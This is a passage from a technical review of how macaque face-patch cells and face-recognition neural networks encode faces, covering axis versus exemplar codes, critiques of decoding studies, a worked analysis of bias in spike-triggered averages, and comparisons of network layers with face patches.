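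Chang and Tsao reached a similar result by simulation. They trained a one-layer network to identify one of 200 faces from the responses of 200 simulated cells, which coded faces either along axes or by plain distance to exemplars. With more than six dimensions, the two kinds of cell supported identification about equally well, and with fewer, the exemplar cells did better. The axis cells had an advantage when the network received only ten inputs or when the inputs were very noisy. That may be a reason for the brain to use axes, but an experimenter who has only a decoding score still can't tell which code the cells use. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* decoded identity from ML cells and likewise could not determine whether the cells coded faces by their features or by their departure from an average face.

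### Tuning at right angles to the axis

Axis and exemplar codes differ in how a cell responds when a face changes in a direction at right angles to the cell's axis. In an axis code, the response stays the same. In an exemplar code, the response should fall as the face moves away from the exemplar on either side, giving a bell-shaped curve.

For each AM cell, Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 random directions at right angles to the STA, kept the 300 along which the faces varied most, and averaged the cell's tuning over them. The average curve was nearly flat. They used only the appearance dimensions because AM cells' tolerance of shape changes could have produced flat tuning by itself.

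Part of that flatness is automatic. If the face coordinates average zero, the covariance between a cell's response and a face's position along any direction *u* equals the cell's mean response times STA · *u*. This is zero at right angles to the STA, whatever code the cell uses, so the analysis could not have found an overall slope there. It could have found a bell-shaped curve, and it did for simulated exemplar cells. Chang and Tsao gave each simulated cell the noise and sparseness of a real AM cell (sparseness is how far a cell's response is confined to a few faces), and the curves were clearly bell-shaped. The curves were also clearly bell-shaped for simulated cells that stored 81 pictures of one person, with nine views in each of nine positions, and responded according to the best match.

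An exemplar very far from the average face is harder to rule out. The synthetic faces' coordinate vectors had an average length of about 1. If an exemplar lies at distance 1 from the average face, moving 0.67 sideways from the average face increases the distance to the exemplar by 20%. If it lies at distance 2, the increase is only about 5%. So the bell-shaped tuning curve flattens as the exemplar gets further away, and in the limit an exemplar cell is an axis cell. Chang and Tsao therefore also simulated exemplars at distance 2, further out than any of the 200 real faces, and the AM cells' tuning was still flatter. An exemplar much further away would not correspond to anyone's face.

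In a more direct test, they computed a cell's STA while still recording from it and built 144 new faces on a 12-by-12 grid. One side of the grid ran along the STA, and the other ran along the direction at right angles to it in which appearance varied most. These faces were evenly spaced, so the arithmetic that guarantees a zero slope in the original set no longer applied. Across 22 cells, responses varied on average 8.5% as much along the second direction as along the STA. Faces that looked like completely different people produced almost the same response if they had the same position on the cell's axis.

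Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, the word for physically different lights that look the same colour. Metamers also explain why some AM cells seemed to recognise only a few individuals. The responses of these cells rise steeply near one end of the axis, so few faces activate them strongly, and those faces may have little in common apart from their position on the axis.

The axis model also predicted firing rates better than the exemplar model. Chang and Tsao fitted both models to responses to 1,900 faces and tested them on 100 others, which they had shown more often to reduce noise. Across 32 cells, the axis model explained 57% of the variance and the exemplar model 42%. Because the cells' responses to the same face varied, even a perfect model could have explained only about 71%, so the axis model missed roughly a fifth of the explainable variance.

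The result also holds for profiles and monkey faces. Chang and Tsao measured the appearance axes of 46 AM cells with both profile and frontal faces, and the two sets of axes correlated strongly. Liang She and colleagues found ramps again in AM using 1,000 monkey faces from a 120-parameter space, but they also found that the axis can change when a face is familiar.

Chang and Tsao also tested the two models on a small convolutional network they had trained to identify 500 people. The axis model explained 80% of the variance in the network's final units and the exemplar model 67.5%, even though training had given the network no information about face space. These classifying units each compute a weighted sum with no ReLU after it, which may favour the axis model. Although the units' tuning resembled that of face cells, weighted sums of 52 units explained only 30% of the variance in the cells'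 responses.

Chang and Tsao found metamers for nearly every cell they tested, so they concluded that the face patches measure faces and that explicit identification happens somewhere later. Cells elsewhere in the brain seem to use other codes. Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,581 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 19 neurosurgical patients. Some responded to faces within a particular region of a feature space, regardless of whose faces they were, so they encoded neither an axis nor one person.

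### Would round fruits do as well?

In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected that Chang and Tsao had set no null hypothesis to define what would count as poor decoding or encoding. They asked whether face cells would respond any differently if the same procedure were used to build a linear space from pictures of round fruits. They also questioned whether a space with 50 dimensions could give any other pattern, and why pooling cells from two monkeys' brains should help. They ended with an analogy to speech. Different spoken words probably produce different activity in a monkey's auditory cortex, so a decoder might reconstruct the words, but this would not explain how people understand language.

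This criticism of the decoding results is largely right. Pooling cells from two monkeys helps because a linear decoder benefits from any additional cells with different axes and independent noise, whichever monkey they come from. The decoder is therefore not a model of anything that happens inside one monkey.

The objection has less force against the tuning evidence, where simulated exemplar cells served as the null hypothesis. Tested with the same faces, in the same space and with matched noise, these cells failed the test for flat tuning, so a high-dimensional space does not make every cell look like an axis cell. Fifty-dimensional spaces also differ in how well they predict responses. When Chang and Tsao applied principal components analysis directly to the pictures, without aligning the landmarks first, the axis model explained only 30% of the variance. With 200 components, it explained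 only 23% because it overfitted.

That comparison space still came from faces, so it does not settle the question about fruit. Later work suggests that the answer is partly yes. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, face cells also had axes for non-face objects in a 60-dimensional space of features from an object-recognition network, but a cell's object axis differed from its face axis. A space built from fruit might therefore yield an axis for a face cell, but probably not the one that describes its responses to faces.

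*What computational model provides the best explanation of face representations* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2020) compared many models of AM cells' responses to photographs of real faces. The shape-and-appearance space explained the responses better than every other model except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify images of things other than faces, which equalled it on some sets of photographs and did worse on others. A good linear description of AM cells evidently does not require coordinates derived from faces. The flat tuning is therefore good evidence that AM cells encode axes rather than exemplars, but much weaker evidence that the axes belong to a coordinate system specific to faces.

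Rossion and Taubert also doubt that monkeys recognise individuals by their faces in the way people do. In the laboratory, monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell other monkeys' faces apart, and they do worse with new pictures. Even removing the cortex of the superior temporal sulcus on both sides, where most face cells have been recorded, had only a small effect on their recognition of individual faces. These findings don't conflict with the tuning curves, but they are a reason to be careful with the phrase "code for facial identity", because a cell's firing can track differences between human faces very precisely in an animal that makes little use of them.

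### Eyes, mouths and whole faces

An axis in face space can correspond to almost any change in a face. Most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions alter several features at once, so one might expect a cell tuned to a mixture of them to respond to the face as a whole. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* by exchanging parts between photographs of ten monkeys.

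Waidmann and colleagues cut each photograph into eyes, mouth, outer face and body, and blended the pieces into realistic new images. Every pair of eyes appeared with every mouth, every inner face with every outer face, every head with every body, and every monkey against each of ten background scenes. Including the separate parts, and with everything at three sizes, there were 1,350 images, each shown at least ten times. This took longer than an ordinary recording session allows, so they used implanted bundles of fine wires that could follow the same cells for one to two weeks. They recorded 208 face-selective cells, 80 in AM and 128 in a neighbouring patch, AF (anterior fundus).

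The variance in each cell's responses was divided among the two exchanged parts and their interaction, meaning any effect of a particular combination beyond the separate effects of its parts. In one AM cell, the eyes accounted for about 38% of the variance and the mouth for about 2%. The cell preferred one monkey's eyes, even when they appeared with another monkey's mouth, head or body. Most cells had a similar bias towards one part. In AM, the eyes dominated in 46 of the 80 cells, while many AF cells preferred the mouth or the outer face. Interactions explained very little of the variance in either patch.

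In another experiment with 36 AM cells, Waidmann and colleagues transplanted eyes into complete pictures of other monkeys in natural scenes. The eyes, which took up as little as 0.3% of the image, were the strongest influence on 24 of the cells.

These results surprised Waidmann and colleagues, who had expected the most anterior patches to combine features, but they can be reconciled with the axis code. An axis cell adds up contributions from different coordinates, so if its ramp is fairly straight, changing the eyes has the same effect whichever mouth is below them, and there is no interaction. A cell that responded only when the whole face closely resembled a stored one would show a strong interaction. A cell can also be tuned to several of Chang and Tsao's dimensions and still respond only to the eyes, if its weights cancel out the changes those dimensions make elsewhere in the face.

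The part-swapping results count against the idea that each anterior cell takes in the whole face. They are weaker evidence about the shape of tuning within a part, because ten pairs of eyes are too few to distinguish a steep ramp from a preference for one stored pair. The piece labelled "eyes" also included the eyebrows, the forehead and some surrounding skin, so a cell could still be sensitive to how these are arranged. Waidmann and colleagues point out that information about the whole face might lie in the relative timing of different cells' spikes, in the middle patches, or in areas beyond AM and AF.

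*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), a later study of objects that look like faces, also found that local parts matter more than their arrangement. Most of the features that drove the cells were in the eye-like parts of the picture. Seen alone, these parts are pieces of an object, such as an egg yolk. The study attributes much of face cells' tuning to fairly simple properties like contrast and shape. If that is right, a bowl of round fruit could have some of the same properties.

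## The 2019 comparison of six face-recognition networks with macaque cortex

Chang and Tsao had described face cells as weighted sums of 50 face coordinates, and Dong and colleagues tried the same description on six artificial networks that recognise faces. A general linear model fitted the networks' units fairly well, but a version of the axis model fitted them badly. They took the first result as a "coarse-grained" match with macaque cortex and the second as a "finer-grained" mismatch. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, and the second probably reflects how they estimated the axes.

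### Six networks and three sets of regenerated faces

The six networks differ in design. VGG-Face has 13 convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, while DeepID has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. ResNet-Face, SphereFace and ArcFace are all based on ResNet, a design built for recognising objects, but each is trained to reduce a different measure of error. Light-CNN has 29 layers, and its designers intended it for large collections of photographs with many wrong labels. Dong and colleagues examined the layer just before the classifying layer in each network, and also the two layers below it in VGG-Face.

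The faces came from three public collections. Multi-PIE, a set of laboratory photographs, provided 17,430 images of 249 people with neutral expressions, each person in seven head orientations (up to 45 degrees to either side) and ten kinds of lighting. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 everyday photographs of 5,749 people. MegaFace, another collection of everyday photographs, provided 4,000 images of 80 people.

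Dong and colleagues measured the 25 shape and 25 appearance coordinates of each face in these photographs, generated a new picture from those 50 numbers, and gave the networks the new picture instead of the original. This removed the background, hair and neck, which could otherwise have helped a network identify someone. Every response therefore depended on 50 numbers that the experimenters knew. Chang and Tsao had removed the correlations between dimensions, but the regenerated faces kept the variances and correlations of the real photographs, which matters for the axis model.

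### Two ways to predict a unit's response

The linear model treats a whole layer at once. For *m* units and *n* images it is

$$R = TP + b\,\mathbf{1}_n^{\top}$$

where *R* holds the responses, with one row per unit and one column per image, and *P* holds the 50 coordinates of each image. *T* is an *m*-by-50 table of weights, *b* holds one constant per unit, and the row of ones adds that constant to every image. Each unit therefore has 51 fitted numbers. Dong and colleagues fitted them on one set of images, predicted the responses to another set, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses for each unit.

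They built their axis model in two steps. First they computed a unit's spike-triggered average (STA), using its responses in place of spike counts. Then they projected each face *p* onto the STA and fitted a cubic curve to the result:

$$q = p \cdot \text{STA}, \qquad \hat r = a_0 + a_1 q + a_2 q^2 + a_3 q^3$$

Only the four constants in the curve are fitted to reduce the prediction error. The STA fixes the axis in advance.

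### The results

The average correlations were as follows:

| Units and images | Linear model | Axis model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, layer 14, Multi-PIE | about 0.6 | mostly below 0.25 |
| VGG-Face, layer 15, Multi-PIE | about 0.4 | mostly below 0.25 |
| Last layers of all six networks, LFW and MegaFace | mostly above 0.4 | mostly about 0.25 |

On LFW and MegaFace, the linear model reached correlations of about 0.6 or more for the four more recent networks (ResNet-Face, SphereFace, Light-CNN and ArcFace). In every network, more than 94% of the linear model's correlations and more than 80% of the axis model's were statistically significant. Significance is easy to reach here, because with 1,000 test images a correlation of only 0.08 would be significant at the level used.

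Dong and colleagues also used the responses to estimate the 50 coordinates, then turned the estimates into pictures. The example faces they show look much like the originals with the linear model, but like different faces with the axis model.

Finally, they tested whether the predicted responses could stand in for the real ones in recognising people. On Multi-PIE they divided the images in five ways and adapted VGG-Face to the 249 people, either by retraining only its classifying layer or by retraining every layer. The network's own accuracy depended heavily on what they held out:

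| Images held out for testing | Classifying layer retrained, % correct | All layers retrained, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three head orientations (−45°, 15°, 30°) | 72.70 | 83.73 |
| Two head orientations (−45°, 15°) | 75.74 | 88.05 |
| Four of the ten lightings | 99.54 | 99.01 |
| Four head orientations (−30°, −15°, 0°, 45°) | 58.78 | 72.33 |
| Four orientations, chosen at random | 61.71 | 81.90 |

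The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the responses that each model predicted. Classifiers trained on the linear model's predictions for layers 14 and 15 did about as well as the network or better, while those trained on the axis model's predictions usually did much worse. In verification tests on LFW and MegaFace, the linear model's predicted responses performed nearly as well as the networks' real ones, and the axis model's performed worse.

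### Does the coarse match hold?

Dong and colleagues took their macaque findings from *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* and recorded no neurons themselves. The monkeys in that study had seen different faces from the ones shown to the networks. The two systems therefore match only in that a linear model fits each of them to some degree on its own images.

They nevertheless suggested that one could model the macaque face system just by optimising a network to recognise faces. A later comparison with recorded cells suggests otherwise. *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the model comparison described earlier, reports that networks trained specifically to identify faces did not explain the cells' responses well. A major reason was that the networks' units responded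 less than the neurons do to features irrelevant to identity, such as lighting. A linear model can fit both kinds of response without removing this difference.

A second difficulty is that the pictures vary in only 50 ways, so the response of any unit in any layer, trained or not, must be some function of the 50 coordinates. This leaves open only how close that function is to a weighted sum, and most smooth functions are close to a straight line over a small enough range. The appearance coordinates also start out as weighted sums of pixels in the warped picture, so some of the linearity may come from the way the pictures were made.

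Dong and colleagues do not report how well the same model fits raw pixels or an untrained network, so their results don't show how much of the linear relation comes from the pictures themselves. They argue that linear encoding must be an inherent property of face-recognition networks because six different designs all show it, but all six received pictures made in the same way. In Raman and Hosoya's network, face coordinates could be decoded better from the lower layers than from the higher ones, which they attribute partly to the lower layers being less nonlinear. If the same is true of these six networks, the linear relation survives the later stages of processing rather than being created by them.

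A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 36% of a unit's variance, and 0.4 to 16%. Network units give the same response every time they receive the same picture, so the rest is not noise, and most of the variation in a typical unit's response is some nonlinear function of the coordinates. But in the macaque cells, the axis model missed only about a fifth of the explainable variance. The two results come from different faces, and the everyday photographs were probably harder to model because pose and lighting varied. Even so, the results do not suggest that the networks are as linear as the cells.

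A linear decoder can reconstruct a face well from units that are mostly nonlinear because it combines many of them. If each of 100 units has a correlation of 0.6 with one face coordinate, and the rest of their responses are unrelated to one another, the average of the 100 responses has a correlation of 0.99 with that coordinate. Real units share some of their nonlinear behaviour, so the gain would be smaller, but a layer has many units to combine. Good reconstructions are therefore evidence about the population, but very little evidence that individual units are linear.

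The correlations also don't show which properties of the face the model is predicting. Dong and colleagues' coordinates partly capture head pose, and in Multi-PIE the appearance coordinates must also capture the ten lightings. If a unit still responds to the direction of the head, the model could predict its responses quite well even if the unit doesn't distinguish one person from another. Separating identity from pose and lighting would require fitting the model to differences between people within one pose and lighting.

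#### What the recognition scores measure

The recognition scores look like the best answer to this worry, since the predicted responses identified people as well as the real ones did. A line of algebra shows why they are not. For a face with coordinates *p*, the linear model's predicted response is *Tp* + *b*, and a linear classifier with weights *θ* for one person computes

$$\theta \cdot (Tp + b) = (T^{\top}\theta)\cdot p + \theta\cdot b$$

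The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the 50 coordinates plus a constant, so the classifier uses only a face's coordinates and not the network's responses to the test pictures. Almost any table *T* with 50 independent columns, even one filled with random numbers, would make the same sums available, though the choice of *T* would have some effect because Dong and colleagues penalised large weights. The result is therefore mostly about the coordinates. It shows that 50 are enough to tell the people in Multi-PIE apart about as well as VGG-Face does, which may be useful to engineers.

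Verification is more informative about the networks. It compares two faces by the distance between their predicted responses, which is the length of *T*(*p* − *p*′), so *T* determines how much each coordinate counts. A *T* learned from a good network could give more weight to coordinates that distinguish people and less to those that vary with lighting. Running the same test directly on the coordinates, or with a random *T*, would show how much the network contributed.

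A weaker version of the broad conclusion still holds. In all six networks, a weighted sum of the upper-layer units' responses can recover information about the 50 coordinates, and a weighted sum of those coordinates predicts a modest part of each unit's response.

### Each row of the linear model is an axis

The fine conclusion depends on the axis model's failure, which is logically puzzling because each unit in the linear model meets the requirement for an axis code. A unit's row of *T* is a list of 50 weights, *w*, and its predicted response is *w* · *p* plus a constant. This prediction rises along the direction *w* and does not change along any direction at right angles to *w*.

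The linear model is therefore a special case of the axis model, with *w* as the axis and a straight line in place of the cubic. With a free choice of axis and curve, the axis model must fit the data at least as well as the linear model. It can do worse on new images only by overfitting, and three extra constants per unit are unlikely to cause much overfitting with thousands of images. Yet the correlations fell from around 0.6 to around 0.25, so the choice of axis must have been at fault.

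Regression chooses the axis by finding the weights that best predict the responses, whereas Dong and colleagues' axis model uses the spike-triggered average (STA). Chang and Tsao fitted the weights freely when they predicted firing rates, so the axis model that succeeded in macaques was fitted differently from the one that failed in networks.

### What the STA estimates

The argument that follows is an inference from the published formulas; Dong and colleagues do not make it, and nobody has checked it on their data. Suppose a unit is perfectly linear, with response

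$$r = w\cdot x + b$$

where *x* is the list of face coordinates. Let the coordinates average zero over the images, and let *S* be their covariance matrix, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. With many images, the STA approaches the average of *rx* divided by the average of *r*. The average of *r* is *b*, and the average of *rx* is

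$$E[rx] = E[x\,x^{\top}]\,w + b\,E[x] = Sw$$

because *E*[*xx*ᵀ] is *S* and *E*[*x*] is zero. Hence

$$\text{STA} = \frac{Sw}{b}$$

The STA points along *Sw*, while the unit's true axis is *w*. The calculation in the discussion of macaque cells covers uncorrelated coordinates, for which *S* is diagonal. Correlated coordinates make the problem worse. The STA can then point towards a coordinate that has no effect on the unit, because that coordinate tends to change with one that does.

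The two directions agree for every possible unit only if all the coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Neuroscientists who use the STA know this well. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025), which models learning in visual cortex, requires the distribution of stimuli to be spherically symmetric, and tests its simulated cells with white noise for that reason. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* explains the usual remedy for correlated stimuli, called whitening, which is to multiply the STA by the inverse of *S*. This recovers the right direction because *S*⁻¹*Sw* = *w*.

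Dong and colleagues do not describe any whitening or any rescaling of shape against appearance, although landmark positions and pixel intensities have different units. Principal components analysis produces coordinates with unequal variances unless one equalises them. Because Dong and colleagues ran the analysis separately on shape and appearance, coordinates from the two groups can also be correlated. For instance, turning the head moves the landmarks and changes the shading at the same time.

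#### A unit with two coordinates

A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that faces vary in two uncorrelated ways. The first coordinate, *x*₁, tracks the lighting and has a variance of 100. The second, *x*₂, tracks the distance between the eyes and has a variance of 1. A unit responds mainly to the eyes and only slightly to the lighting:

$$r = 0.03\,x_1 + x_2 + b$$

Regression on these two coordinates recovers the weights 0.03 and 1 and predicts the unit perfectly. The STA points along

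$$Sw = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.03\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is about 70 degrees away from the true axis. Projecting faces onto this direction gives *q* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, up to a constant factor. The eyes account for 92% of the variance in the unit's response, but lighting accounts for 99.9% of the variance in *q*. The correlation between the two is

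$$\frac{w^{\top}S^2w}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}Sw)\,(w^{\top}S^3w)}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{1.09 \times 901}} \approx 0.32$$

So the unit follows an axis code exactly, but the STA version of the axis model explains about a tenth of its variance. The cubic cannot fix this. If the coordinates have a Gaussian distribution, the average response at each value of *q* lies on a straight line, so no curve fitted to *q* does better than 0.32. With other distributions a curve may help a little, but it cannot recover information about the eyes that the projection has obscured.

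### Is the bias large enough?

The numbers in that example are extreme. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 and a unit weights them equally, the STA projection has a correlation of 0.94 with the response. For the correlation to fall from 0.6 to 0.25, the projection would have to correlate with the regression's prediction at only about 0.25/0.6, or 0.42. That requires very unequal variances, strong correlations between coordinates, or both.

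This bias is likely in face-recognition networks. Lighting and pose cause much of the variation among photographs, and training pushes the units to respond weakly to them. The STA then multiplies small weights by large variances, as in the example. Dong and colleagues do not report the variances, so the size of the bias is unknown.

Dong and colleagues say the linear model probably does better because it has many more fitted parameters, 51 per unit against four. But most of the extra parameters set the direction of the axis. In the two-coordinate example, four constants would have been enough if the axis had been right. Dong and colleagues also passed the linear model's predictions through a cubic. This combination is very nearly the axis model that Chang and Tsao fitted to cells, and it described the units about as well as the linear model alone did.

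Whitening the STA would add little to this. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* points out that the correction produces the same least-squares estimate as ordinary regression, so the correlations should return to roughly the linear model's level. A more decisive reanalysis would fit the axis and the cubic together for every unit, fit an exemplar model to the same responses, and compare the two on held-out images. It would then measure each unit's tuning at right angles to the fitted axis. Raman and Hosoya found that this tuning was flat in their own network, using faces with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. If it were also flat in the six networks, the evidence for a finer mismatch would disappear. If it curved clearly, the mismatch would be real, and the curvature might account for some of the variance that the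 linear model misses.

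## Whether one network layer matches one face patch

Raman and Hosoya measured flat tuning as a small part of a larger test. They repeated four published monkey experiments on artificial networks and looked for a layer that reproduced all the known results for one face patch. The top layers came fairly close to AM, but no layer matched ML on every test. This comparison is finer than decoding because it uses the tuning of individual units, without fitted weights that could compensate for differences in how information is arranged across units.

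### Four monkey experiments repeated on a network

The most detailed results come from the seven-layer network described earlier, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. In each layer, Raman and Hosoya kept only the units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects, much as physiologists select face cells.

The comparison used Freiwald and Tsao's photographs of 25 people in eight head orientations. Correlating a layer's responses to every pair of pictures gave a table of similarities, which was then correlated with the corresponding table for each patch. The middle layers were the most like ML, with correlations of 0.56 for layer 3 and 0.55 for layer 5. The top layer's correlation with AM was 0.53. The match with AL was less clear. Its correlation was 0.51 with layers 3 and 5 but only 0.36 with the top layer, and the network treated mirror-image views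 alike only for full profiles, not half-profiles.

The same monkey study found that cells in all three patches still preferred faces to objects when the pictures were about an eighth of full size. The network's top layer kept this preference down to a quarter of full size, smaller than for any other layer. Raman and Hosoya didn't test sizes below a quarter, so the top layer might have matched the cells at smaller sizes.

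For the second experiment they built a 50-dimensional face space by Chang and Tsao's procedure, generated 2,000 faces and computed each unit's spike-triggered average (STA). If *S* is the length of the STA's shape part and *A* the length of its appearance part, the unit's shape preference is

$$\frac{S-A}{S+A}$$

which runs from −1 for pure appearance to 1 for pure shape. The mean was 0.29 in ML and −0.19 in AM. In the network it fell steadily with depth, from 0.12 in layer 1 to −0.04 in layer 3, −0.15 in layer 5 and −0.27 in layer 7. The upper layers therefore resemble AM, and even the most shape-tuned layer falls well short of ML. Small differences between these numbers mean little, because Raman and Hosoya gave all 50 coordinates equal variance and Chang and Tsao did not, which changes what an STA measures.

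The mean correlation between a unit's STA from profile faces and its STA from frontal faces rose from 0.078 in layer 1 to 0.22 in layer 7, compared with 0.31 in AM.

The third experiment used cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes or the size of the irises. Raman and Hosoya showed the network 5,000 random cartoons and counted how many features each unit was tuned to, and how many units were tuned to each feature. They compared both distributions with those for ML using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two distributions have the same form. For features per unit, the similarity was 0.82 in layer 1 but 0.50 in layer 5 and 0.49 in layer 7, no better than for random distributions. Units in the upper layers responded to more features than ML cells do. Units in the lower layers, like ML cells, mostly responded to a few large features, such as the face's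 proportions and the direction it pointed.

The fourth experiment used faces made of 11 flat patches, each with its own brightness. ML cells respond to which of two parts is lighter, and most of their preferences involve the eyes or nose. For a given pair of parts, the cells also prefer the same one to be lighter. In every layer of the network, most preferences involved the forehead, the largest patch. The similarity to ML was below 0.51 in all four layers for which Raman and Hosoya give results, again no better than random.

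| Test | Layers closest to ML | Layers closest to AM |
|---|---|---|
| View and identity | middle | top |
| Tolerance of size | top | top |
| Shape or appearance | lowest | upper |
| Same axis in profile and frontal views | not compared | top |
| Cartoon geometry | lower | not compared |
| Contrast between parts | none better than random | not compared |

AM's tests were easier to match than ML's. AM was never compared with the network on cartoons or contrast, and three of its four tests concern tolerance of changes in size or view, which training a network to name people tends to produce anyway. Raman and Hosoya accept this about tolerance in general, but they had not expected the match in how appearance tuning carries over between views. Even without the extra tests, though, ML doesn't match a single layer. On the three tests used for both patches, ML was closest to the middle layers on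 one, the top layer on another and the lowest layer on the third.

Their explanation is that shape matters little for identifying people, so the network learns to discard information about it during training. If ML keeps that information because the monkey needs it for something, then the face patches do more than identify individuals.

### Networks trained on objects, flowers or nothing

Raman and Hosoya repeated the tests on the much deeper VGG-Face and on six variants of their own network, which had five to nine layers, or half or double the number of filters. The pattern was broadly the same, but two weaker variants, the one with five layers and the one with half the filters, were less tolerant of changes in view.

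They found some of the same pattern in a network trained to classify objects and another trained to classify flowers, although the units' axes carried over less well between views. This counts against the idea that the match with AM comes from learning faces. However, the flower network's designers made it by adjusting a network already trained on objects, and the object photographs include some human faces by accident.

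An untrained network generally did not match the face patches well, but a few of its results were surprisingly close. Raman and Hosoya suspect that this is because the architecture provides local filtering even before training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that face selectivity can also appear without training. Across 100 networks with random weights, an average of 250 units in the fifth convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. These units made up only about 0.6% of the layer, but that is enough to form the kind of "face-selective population" these comparisons use.

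### What the lower layers imply for decoding

In Raman and Hosoya's network, face coordinates are easier to decode from the lower layers than from the higher ones. The lower layers also contain units with the ramp-and-flat tuning of an axis code. Chang and Tsao had found this tuning in the last units of their own network, where it seemed to result from learning to recognise faces.

Some algebra, which is not in either paper, shows why it should appear so early. A unit in the first layer applies a filter *w* to the picture *I*, adds a constant *c* and passes the result through ReLU. For faces that differ only in appearance, the picture is close to the average picture plus a weighted sum of the appearance directions *u*ₖ, so

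$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot I + c) \approx \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_k (w\cdot u_k)\, f_k\Big)$$

where *b* collects the constants. This is the axis code *r* = *g*(*s* · *f*), with *s*ₖ = *w* · *u*ₖ and ReLU as the curve *g*. An edge filter that happens to lie over an eyebrow therefore has an axis in face space and is flat at right angles to it, although it has nothing to do with recognising anyone. Changes in shape move the eyebrow, so for them the relation holds only over small ranges.

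Raman and Hosoya give a similar reason, that simple local filters interact easily with the parameters that generate the faces. They add that such units perhaps should not count as face-selective. The units may meet the usual criterion because faces have strong contrast around the eyes.

Ramp-and-flat tuning to frontal faces is therefore weak evidence that a network shares anything specific with AM. A first-layer filter cannot keep its axis when the head turns, because the feature it covered, such as an eyebrow, has moved. When Raman and Hosoya decoded a mixture of frontal and profile faces, only the top layer did about equally well on both, as AM does. The correlation between frontal and profile axes nearly triples from the bottom layer to the top, and it distinguishes the layers much better than ramp-and-flat tuning does.

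### Why a mismatch counts for more than a match

Tuning experiments reduce a population to a few summary numbers, and very different populations can have the same summary. If every unit in one layer has a shape preference of 0, while half the units in another have 0.5 and half have −0.5, both layers have a mean of 0. But if two populations have different means, they can't have the same distribution of tuning. Raman and Hosoya therefore count a clear failure to reproduce the tuning as strong evidence against the model, a valid form of argument that Guest and Martin found to be rare. A success might only mean that the experimenter chose pictures on which many models agree. Fitting a linear map from units to cells lets experimenters choose pictures more freely, but then any success is partly due to the regression.

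The argument against the model combines results from studies that recorded different cells in ML, so it depends on Raman and Hosoya's assumption that each study sampled the whole patch without much bias. They know of no evidence for or against this assumption. If one study recorded mainly from a shape-tuned cluster in ML and another mainly from a view-tuned one, then no single population in the monkey has all the properties that Raman and Hosoya required of a layer.

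Raman and Hosoya also allow that a patch may correspond to several layers together, which their method could not detect. Combining low and middle layers might well satisfy both the shape and view tests. It would help less with contrast, because the forehead dominates in every layer and would still dominate if the layers were simply pooled. Selecting only units with suitable preferences could avoid this problem, but with enough layers and freedom to choose, one could produce almost any tuning profile, so a match would mean very little. Raman and Hosoya's result is strong evidence against a one-to-one pairing of ML with a layer in these networks, but it doesn't rule out looser correspondences.

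### Mirror-symmetric tuning and its cause

Networks also develop mirror-symmetric tuning like that of AL cells. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) explains why.

They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects, 25 in each of nine categories including faces, from nine directions between left and right profile. For each object, they made a table of how differently a layer responded to each pair of views, then correlated the table with its mirror image. A high correlation means the layer distinguishes between views but not between a left view and the matching right view. In AlexNet, a network trained on object photographs, the correlation for faces was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. This jump did not occur in an untrained network.

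Two conditions produce it. One is that reflecting a picture reflects the pattern of responses in the convolutional layers. If *f* is the computation up to the last of these layers and *g* is left-right reflection, this property, called equivariance, is *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). The other condition is pooling over the whole picture by a later stage *h*, which registers the features present but not where they are. Then

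$$h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))$$

and a picture and its mirror image produce the same response. A frontal face still produces a different one, because it contains different local features from a profile.

The architecture supplies the pooling. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions, the mirror-symmetric tuning hardly changed. Equivariance has to come from training. To find out what kind of training produces it, they trained one small architecture on several tasks. A network trained on ten categories of roughly symmetrical objects, such as cars and cats, developed mirror-symmetric tuning to faces even though its training set contained no human faces. A network trained on house numbers, most of which are asymmetrical, developed very little of this tuning.

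They then reflected half of the house numbers. When a reflected 7 was still labeled as a 7, the tuning to faces appeared. When the reflected digits were labeled as ten new categories, the tuning was weak again. Only the labels differed between the two cases, so the cause must be that the network had to ignore the difference between left and right.

This is better evidence than another match between a layer and a patch, because changing the proposed cause made the tuning appear or disappear. It also fits the recordings. Farzmahdi and colleagues reanalysed Freiwald and Tsao's data and found that AL was most similar to AlexNet's first fully connected layer, while ML and MF were most similar to the last convolutional layers. This match is clearer than the one Raman and Hosoya found for AL, but it comes from a different network, with the pictures' backgrounds removed, and concerns only the view-and-identity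 experiment.

The simulations show that AL's tuning can arise this way, and Farzmahdi and colleagues claim only that. Earlier models produced the tuning by other means, including a simple learning rule applied to rotating faces. Other models reached full tolerance of view without a mirror-symmetric stage. The vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on convolution, does not develop the tuning.

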